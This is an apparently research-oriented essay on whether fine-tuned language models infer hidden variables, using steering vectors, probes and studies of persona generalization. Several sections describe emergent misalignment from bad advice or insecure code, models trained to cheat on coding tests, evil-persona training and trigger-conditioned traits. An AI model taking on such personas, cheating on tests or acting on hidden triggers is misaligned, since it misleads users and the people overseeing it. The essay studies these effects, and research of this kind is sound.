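The fine-tuning data in *Connecting the Dots* never mention food, so any association between distances and dishes would have to come from pretraining. The association would also come from pretraining in a model that goes from insecure code to malice because the two often occur together in text. After a model has inferred that City 50337 is Paris, it may well use an association to get from Paris to boeuf bourguignon. Association is a rival to latent inference only if the model uses it to get from the training data to the answer without inferring the hidden variable z.

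### Sports teams and politics

Sometimes neither inference nor association predicts the result. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from coastal US states as its favorites and another to name teams from the South. Each dataset had just under 100 examples, all with the same question. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative, because of the regions' political associations.

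Both models changed their answers to nine political questions fixed in advance, but in similar ways. Both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. They often rated their support for the immigration agency ICE at 0 out of 9, whereas the original model gave 5.

Terry suggests two explanations. The training taught the model to state opinions, which the original model usually denies having. The models also became less coherent, which could have spread their answers over a wider range. For example, one model rated its support for gay marriage at 1, then said it had meant 9. The coastal model rules out inference of a conservative persona as the reason for the Southern model's greater support for gun rights. If Terry had trained only the Southern model, the result might have looked like such inference. The test might have missed a weak partisan effect, because it used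 one run per dataset and some states, such as Florida, are both coastal and Southern.

### Predicting how far a persona spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the rate of a trained behavior in one subject predicts its rate in another. They trained five models to be unsafe or sycophantic in one subject, such as medicine, and tested them in others, such as home repairs. For each pair of subjects,

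Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where p_in and p_out are the rates in the trained and untrained subjects, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.8. A model that is unsafe in 50 percent of its medical answers should then be unsafe in 31 percent of its answers about repairs, and one at 84 percent should reach about 62 percent.

The same line fitted different models and learning rates well. It was less accurate for models left out of the fit, typically explaining 67 percent of the variation in unsafe behavior and 94 percent in sycophancy.

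A single latent persona could produce such a line. Let s be the persona's strength, and suppose a model answers a prompt unsafely whenever s exceeds that prompt's threshold. If the thresholds within a subject are normally distributed with mean t and standard deviation σ, the unsafe rate is Φ((s − t)/σ). Eliminating s from the equations for the two subjects gives a straight line between their probit-transformed unsafe rates, with slope σ_in/σ_out. More training changes s, which moves a model along the line but leaves the line itself unchanged. However, s could equally be the size of a change in representations that the two subjects share, with no persona involved.

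The slope did change when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers. Between medicine and home repairs, it was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Models could therefore be equally unsafe in medicine but differ in how much this spread to home repairs, which a single strength s can't explain. For sycophancy, the slope was close to 1 for both sets of layers.

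Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model has a default persona that affects its behavior in every context, and more local personas that particular system prompts bring out. Training should therefore spread a behavior widely if it changes the default persona, but not if it changes a local one. They fine-tuned two models on each of four behaviors, including mentioning goblins, with each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others. The further the training prompt was from the default in the original model's activations, the more narrowly the behavior spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

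Zhao and colleagues then moved some prompts closer to the default. They first trained Qwen3-4B to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, then trained it to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt. The cheating spread completely, with narrowness falling from 18.5 points to about zero. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation, but plain similarity could explain both. If the default lies near the middle of the 15 prompts, a prompt close to it is also close to most of the others. They tested models trained under each prompt on all the others, so they could check whether spread from one prompt to another depends on the distance between the two or on the first prompt's distance from the default.

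### The case for a persona

One argument that the hidden variable is a persona is that behavior can spread between very different subjects. *The persona selection model*, which treats training examples as evidence about the assistant's character, describes a model that learned archaic bird names and then said that the United States has 38 states. Questions about birds and states have little in common, but someone living in the late nineteenth century would give both answers.

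Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared training on incorrect advice with training on replies written in an evil character, using questions from the same source. The evil replies caused much more misalignment than the incorrect advice, which caused almost none. Distance between prompts can't explain this difference, because it doesn't depend on the replies. But the evil replies also contained more harmful behavior that could spread, so the result doesn't show that the models inferred a character from indirect evidence.

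Su and colleagues also trained models to express a trait only when a trigger phrase was present. They distinguish a model's character, a lasting disposition, from the persona it shows in a given context, and they allow that a bad character may stay dormant. That possibility explains conditional misalignment, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since good behavior is no longer evidence against a bad character. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to predict which contexts will bring the character out.

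*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the most direct support. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical replies after describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in the model's activations to find a few persona directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

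This shows that a structure related to persona can control broad misalignment, but not that training on bad advice leads the model to infer who wrote it. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so there may have been nothing to generalize. The structure may also differ between training datasets. Nadaf found that three models trained on different kinds of advice had changed in nearly the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports similar agreement between advice datasets, but almost none between medical advice and insecure code in Olmo. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

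### Near and far questions

A better test would vary similarity to the training data separately from dependence on z. It would include questions that resemble the training data but whose answers don't depend on z, and questions that don't resemble it but whose answers do. The table gives examples for City 50337 and the change each account predicts after fine-tuning.

| Question | Inference of z | Inference of z tied to a context | Spread by similarity |
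|---|---|---|---|
| Close, depends on z: How far is City 50337 from Lima, a city left out of training? | Answer fits Paris | Answer fits Paris | Answer resembles trained replies |
| Close, independent of z: How far is Lima from Sydney? | No change | No change | Answer drifts toward trained replies |
| Far, depends on z: Which river does a nurse in City 50337 cross on the way to work? | The Seine | Little change | Little change |
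| Far, independent of z: Which river does a nurse in Rome cross on the way to work? | No change | No change | No change |

The third question distinguishes the account in which the model uses a value of z everywhere from the other two accounts, and the second question distinguishes those two from each other. Lima is about 12,800 kilometers from Sydney. If the fine-tuned model's answer moves toward 16,900 kilometers, the distance it was trained to give between City 50337 and Sydney, then training has affected its answer to a question unrelated to the hidden city.

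The model could still answer the question about the nurse through a shortcut, because the code itself may have become associated with France. The scrambled-distance control would reveal an association that depends only on which words occur together. Including a code whose identity is stated in training would show whether the model can answer such a question at all.

For a persona, the training data could consist of bad medical advice that always earns a particular clinic money, so that z is the assistant's greed on the clinic's behalf. A question close to the training data, but where greed makes no difference, could come from a patient who lives abroad and can't use the clinic. A greedy assistant has no reason to mislead this patient, but a model that has only learned to give bad medical advice may still do so. A question far from the training data, but where greed matters, might ask which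 of two suppliers the clinic's charity should pay, when the clinic owns the more expensive one. Training a second model on equally bad advice that profits nobody would show how much of the effect is unrelated to greed.

The data behind *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* already allow a rough version of this test. Its 2,000 unfiltered prompts include many that a model instructed to be evil still answered harmlessly, so an evil persona should have little effect on the answers to them. Researchers could compare these prompts with ones that passed the filter and are equally distant from the training data. If only distance matters, fine-tuning should make answers more harmful by the same amount in both groups. A larger increase for the prompts that passed the filter would be consistent with a persona, but it could also mean that those prompts leave more room for harm, so the comparison should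 also match the two groups on open-endedness.

The choice of distance measure can reverse the result, as it did with Gemma, so researchers need to choose both the layer and the measure before they see any results.

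## Evidence from inside the model on when inference happens

Behavior alone can hardly show whether a fine-tuned model linked City 50337 to Paris during training or combines stored distances each time a question depends on the location. Evans suggests that in inductive tasks such as Locations, some of the reasoning may happen during training, "as the LLM learns a way to compress the data". In this case, a single location is a much shorter summary than the 5,045 documents about it.

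### The same examples in the prompt

The main argument for inference during training is that GPT-3.5 couldn't infer z on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning when its prompt contained training documents, so it probably couldn't infer z from recalled documents either. The prompts contained 10, 100 or 200 documents, and the researchers didn't let the model reason in writing. For Locations, they made the task easier by choosing documents about the code in question and the most populous known cities, and they reported the best result of the three prompt lengths. GPT-3.5 still did no better than the baseline.

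Fine-tuning used far more examples than prompting, up to 32,000 relevant ones in Parity Learning, but a lack of information in the prompt doesn't explain the failure. Ten distances are almost always enough to rule out Brussels, and 200 parity sums would almost certainly determine all eight variables. *Connecting the Dots* reports little or no improvement between 10 and 200 examples, and scores in Mixture of Functions fell as the prompt grew. Lampinen and colleagues also found that long prompts caused interference, so they prompted with only an eighth of the documents in their largest dataset. GPT-3.5 was apparently limited by how much it could work out in one forward pass.

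Stronger models may not have this limit. With the documents in its prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 on Locations, but worse than fine-tuned models. Ryan Greenblatt showed in 2025 that recent models can combine two or three facts without writing out their reasoning. Even GPT-3.5 was better at composing two functions from examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The argument is therefore fairly good for GPT-3.5 on three of the five tasks, but it doesn't extend to current models.

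A fairer comparison would use the fine-tuned model instead of the original, because it was trained on thousands of distances. Researchers could put 200 distances for a new code in its prompt and ask for the city. If it failed, it would be even less likely that it had worked out City 50337 from recalled distances. If it succeeded, that would show it can combine distances at question time, though it might not do so for City 50337.

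During fine-tuning, a model doesn't draw every conclusion that the documents support. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training set in its prompt and write out inferences connecting each document to the others. Adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data greatly improved the results, which sometimes exceeded those from prompting. The additions should have helped much less if ordinary fine-tuning had already produced the same inferences. However, some of the gain may have come from more varied wording.

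The experiment with new symbols in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* shows more clearly when inference happens, because training changed only the symbols' own vectors. Models trained on a < b and b < c were then asked whether a < c. That question doesn't contain b, so the model doesn't use b's vector to answer it. The models still mostly did better than chance, so training must already have changed the vectors for a and c in a way that reflects their relation to b, perhaps by placing all three on a scale.

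### One added vector

More direct evidence comes from activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token of a prompt. Linear probes, also used in the work on training order, predict a property from these numbers, such as which country a city is in. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model toward a concept.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B by adding a small adapter to a single layer and leaving the original weights unchanged. They recorded the vector the adapter added to the activations at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In almost all of the 780 possible pairs of these 40 vectors, the two vectors lay close to the same line. The adapter therefore acted much like a steering vector, even on text unrelated to its training.

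Their description of this result as a "constant vector" is slightly too strong. They compared the additions by absolute cosine similarity, which ignores length and sign. An adapter could pass this test even if its additions were large on some tokens, small on others and reversed on a few.

In their next experiment, which avoids this problem, they discarded the adapter and trained a single steering vector from scratch on the same examples. For Functions and Locations, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name. On held-out questions, such as what the function computes or which city the code stands for, these vectors did at least as well as the adapters.

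This is good evidence that training can set z in advance. The rest of the model was frozen, so it could not learn to unpack a list of distances from the vector. It could use the vector only through mechanisms learned in pretraining, which already handle cities and functions. The most likely explanation is that training found a vector that makes the code act like the name of Tokyo, the hidden city in the researchers' main example. For the function 3x + 2, an adapter worked best at layer 2, so the model had very little computation before that point to recall and combine examples.

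It is less clear that ordinary fine-tuning works this way. With adapters in every layer, Gemma essentially failed the held-out tests on both Functions and Locations, possibly because it overfitted. OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning procedure, so GPT-3.5 may have learned City 50337 quite differently. A vector may also reproduce only part of what training does. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested models on 137 questions where they should rely on a supplied text. The original model did so on 64, a steered model on 80 and a trained model on 104, so steering recovered only 40 percent of the gain from training.

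A constant push may also be a side effect of narrow training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference in activations revealed the subject of the training, and adding more of it made the models write text like their training data. When the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training, most of this difference disappeared. The Locations data are also narrow, since every prompt opens with the same instruction and asks about a distance or direction.

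One of the 33 models had trained only on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When the researchers translated its activation difference into tokens, the ten most likely included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". So the preference was present before anyone asked about animals, although no training document mentioned an animal. But subliminal learning can transfer a preference without the model inferring it, so finding z in a model before a question is evidence about when the model acquired it, not how.

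### Is a push toward a concept an inference?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model already represents the hidden concept and has circuits that use it, so training only has to find a vector that activates this representation. One could call that the simplest shortcut that passes the tests. Gradient descent adjusts the vector to lower the loss, and the model never reasons from one distance to the next. Huang and colleagues likewise attribute such generalization to gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions.

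But a vector that makes a code act like "Tokyo" represents z, which a shortcut, as defined here, does not do. The distances determined which city the vector stands for. If the model then uses the vector to answer questions about food, language and rivers, it is performing latent inference, however simple the mechanism.

The case is weaker for another of their tasks, in which a model trained to choose risky options described itself as risk-seeking. They added the vector at the last token of every prompt, regardless of topic, so it might make risk-related words more likely everywhere without representing anything about the assistant. Researchers could test this by asking the steered model to describe a cautious friend. If the model also describes the friend as risk-seeking, the vector does not represent a trait of the assistant.

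A vector can also produce conditional behavior that the model can't accurately describe. In another task, the model had to choose risky options only when a trigger was present. A single vector, added whether or not the trigger was present, made the model's choices nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. But the model answered questions about the trigger worse than it had before training. Models with adapters also failed on these questions.

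*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes that steering changes a model's prior probability for a concept, while examples in the prompt supply evidence for or against it. Suppose a model starts at even odds between Paris and Tokyo, a steering vector adds 6 to the log-odds of Paris over Tokyo, and each distance from Tokyo in the prompt subtracts 1.5. Four distances would bring the model back to even odds. If the vector's effect on the log-odds is proportional to its length, a vector twice as long would require eight.

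The theory's own tests concern personas, but researchers could run this test on City 50337. A proportional result would mean that the learned vector behaves like a prior when the model answers. It wouldn't show that training weighted the original distances according to Bayes' rule, because a vector that researchers made themselves could produce the same result.

### The tag that probes could not find

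In their experiment with reliable and unreliable tags, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used probes to test whether a model checks a definition's tag when it answers. They recorded activations while the model answered questions about an alias, then trained one probe to predict whether the alias had been defined and another to predict which tag its definition had. Neither probe did better than guessing on new aliases.

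A probe can fail because it has too few examples, because it is applied to the wrong token, or because the model stores the information in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The first two reasons are less likely here because the same kind of probe succeeded in a second version of the experiment, where the definitions put the alias before the tag instead of the usual reverse order. The training loss rewards predicting the tag from the alias only when the alias comes first, as with the reversal curse.

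The model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag in both orders, so this difference doesn't seem to depend on a readable tag. The tag may already have had its effect during training, by changing how much each definition altered the weights. But the failed probes don't rule out all retrieval at question time. The model could have learned to retrieve only from where it stores reliable definitions, without identifying any tag. The researchers also probed aliases from the first stage of training, whereas the main evidence that tags affect learning comes from the second.

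The other probe failed to detect which aliases had definitions, even though reliable definitions had improved the model's answers. The model may have learned the information in a definition about a person without storing the fact that the definition existed. A probe for individual training distances could fail in the same way in a model that had learned the location of City 50337. It would be better to probe for properties of the hidden city, Paris, such as its country or latitude.

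A model may never use the information that a successful probe finds. For example, *Fresh in Memory*, by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, found that the order of training can be read from activations, but this doesn't show that the order affects the model's ordinary answers.

### Acting on a belief

The flight-recommendation study by Tsvilodub and colleagues distinguishes what a model represents from what it uses. It sets four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker: the model should recommend the flight an ideal Bayesian assistant would, represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, use those beliefs when making the recommendation, and convert them into choices by expected utility.

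The model infers the hidden variable, a user's flight preferences, from earlier choices in the prompt. The study is therefore about inference at question time, and it is useful here for its methods.

Both fine-tuned models met the requirements for behavior and representation, though the one trained on an ideal assistant's recommendations did better than the one trained on users' true choices. When the model trained on recommendations was wrong, it usually leaned toward the ideal assistant's second choice. It was also the only model to meet the other two requirements, though only in part.

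The researchers swapped beliefs between the models to test whether the difference came from the beliefs themselves or from how the models used them. They averaged one model's activations for a strong preference, such as a dislike of high prices, and inserted the average into the other model. The table shows how often the resulting recommendation matched the inserted belief, including cases where the belief required no change.

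| Model making the recommendation | Beliefs from the model trained on Bayesian recommendations | Beliefs from the model trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Bayesian recommendations | 77% | 61% |
| Trained on true choices | 61% | 52% |

Better beliefs help both models, but the model trained on Bayesian recommendations also makes better use of whichever beliefs it receives. The two 61 percent scores may be too low, because activations from one model may not represent quite the same thing in the other.

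A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The researchers read each model's beliefs with probes and used the exact formula to calculate the best flight from them. For the model trained on Bayesian recommendations, the calculated choice was correct 86 percent of the time and the model's own answer 84 percent. For the other model, the figures were 78 and 69 percent, so it contained useful information that it didn't fully use.

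To change a belief, the researchers edited 33 tokens across eight layers, because editing one token in one layer had no effect. Probes could still read the belief in the upper layers, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation. A researcher who edited only the layer where probes read the belief best might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the belief.

### Changing the stored city

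Changing activations in this way can't show when a model identified City 50337. A model that combined the distances only when asked a question would also form a temporary estimate that the city is Paris, and changing that estimate would change its answers. The decisive test is to alter the z that training left in the weights, before asking any questions, and see whether all the answers about City 50337 change together.

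Wang and colleagues' single-vector models suit this kind of test because one vector holds everything they learned in fine-tuning. Researchers could adjust the Paris vector using only questions about the city's name, until the model says "Tokyo", and then ask it the other questions. If those answers depend on an inferred city, the distance it gives to Sydney should fall from about 16,900 kilometers to about 7,800, although the adjustment never involved distances. Replacing the whole vector with one trained on Tokyo would be weaker evidence, because it would change every answer even if the vectors only stored separate replies.

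In a model with ordinary fine-tuning, researchers could also make the opposite change by overwriting many of the trained distances with a method that edits single facts. They would use editing rather than further training because training on new distances would give the model new evidence about z. The table shows what each account predicts.

| Change to the weights | One stored value of z | Distances combined at question time | A separate reply to each question |
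|---|---|---|---|
| The model now names Tokyo | Food and distances also fit Tokyo | Trained distances still fit Paris | Only the name changes |
| Many trained distances now fit Tokyo | Name and food still fit Paris | Name and food shift toward Tokyo | Only those distances change |

A positive result in the first row could still mislead. Wang and colleagues subtracted the activations for a code from those for the real name and added the difference to the original model. In early layers, this worked well on the held-out questions, although the model had never trained on any distances. An edit might also install Tokyo in a model whose earlier answers didn't depend on a stored city. Researchers should therefore also test removing the link to Paris without adding another city. If one stored value produced all the answers, they should all fail together, while the model should still answer questions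 that mention Paris by name.

Finding the link may be hard. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, vectors trained with different random seeds pointed in quite different directions, and none was close to the difference between the real name and the code. The tokens closest to the Tokyo vector included "URI" and "engender", which are unrelated to Japan.

The scoring should distinguish interventions that shift the answer to the expected one from those that only disrupt it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) makes this distinction for small calculations by swapping internal states between two prompts that differ in an intermediate result. At the earliest position, the swap changed the answer in 98.7 percent of cases and produced the other prompt's answer in 90.1 percent. For City 50337, only answers that fit Tokyo should count as the expected change. Controls could include random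 changes of the same size and questions about the other codes.

Some answers may stay the same because the edit is too weak for those questions, and others may change because the edit affects unrelated concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists both among the possible reasons steering often fails. Researchers should try edits of several sizes and check whether the answers about food, language and distance switch at about the same edit size.

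Researchers can also run an easier preliminary test without changing anything inside the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates one hidden number from some of a model's responses to a case and uses it to predict the rest. With many runs on City 50337, researchers could similarly check whether a model's answers about the city's country and language predict its answer about food. If they don't, the answers probably don't come from a single stored city. Even if they do, researchers still need the intervention, because better-trained models might simply do better on every question.
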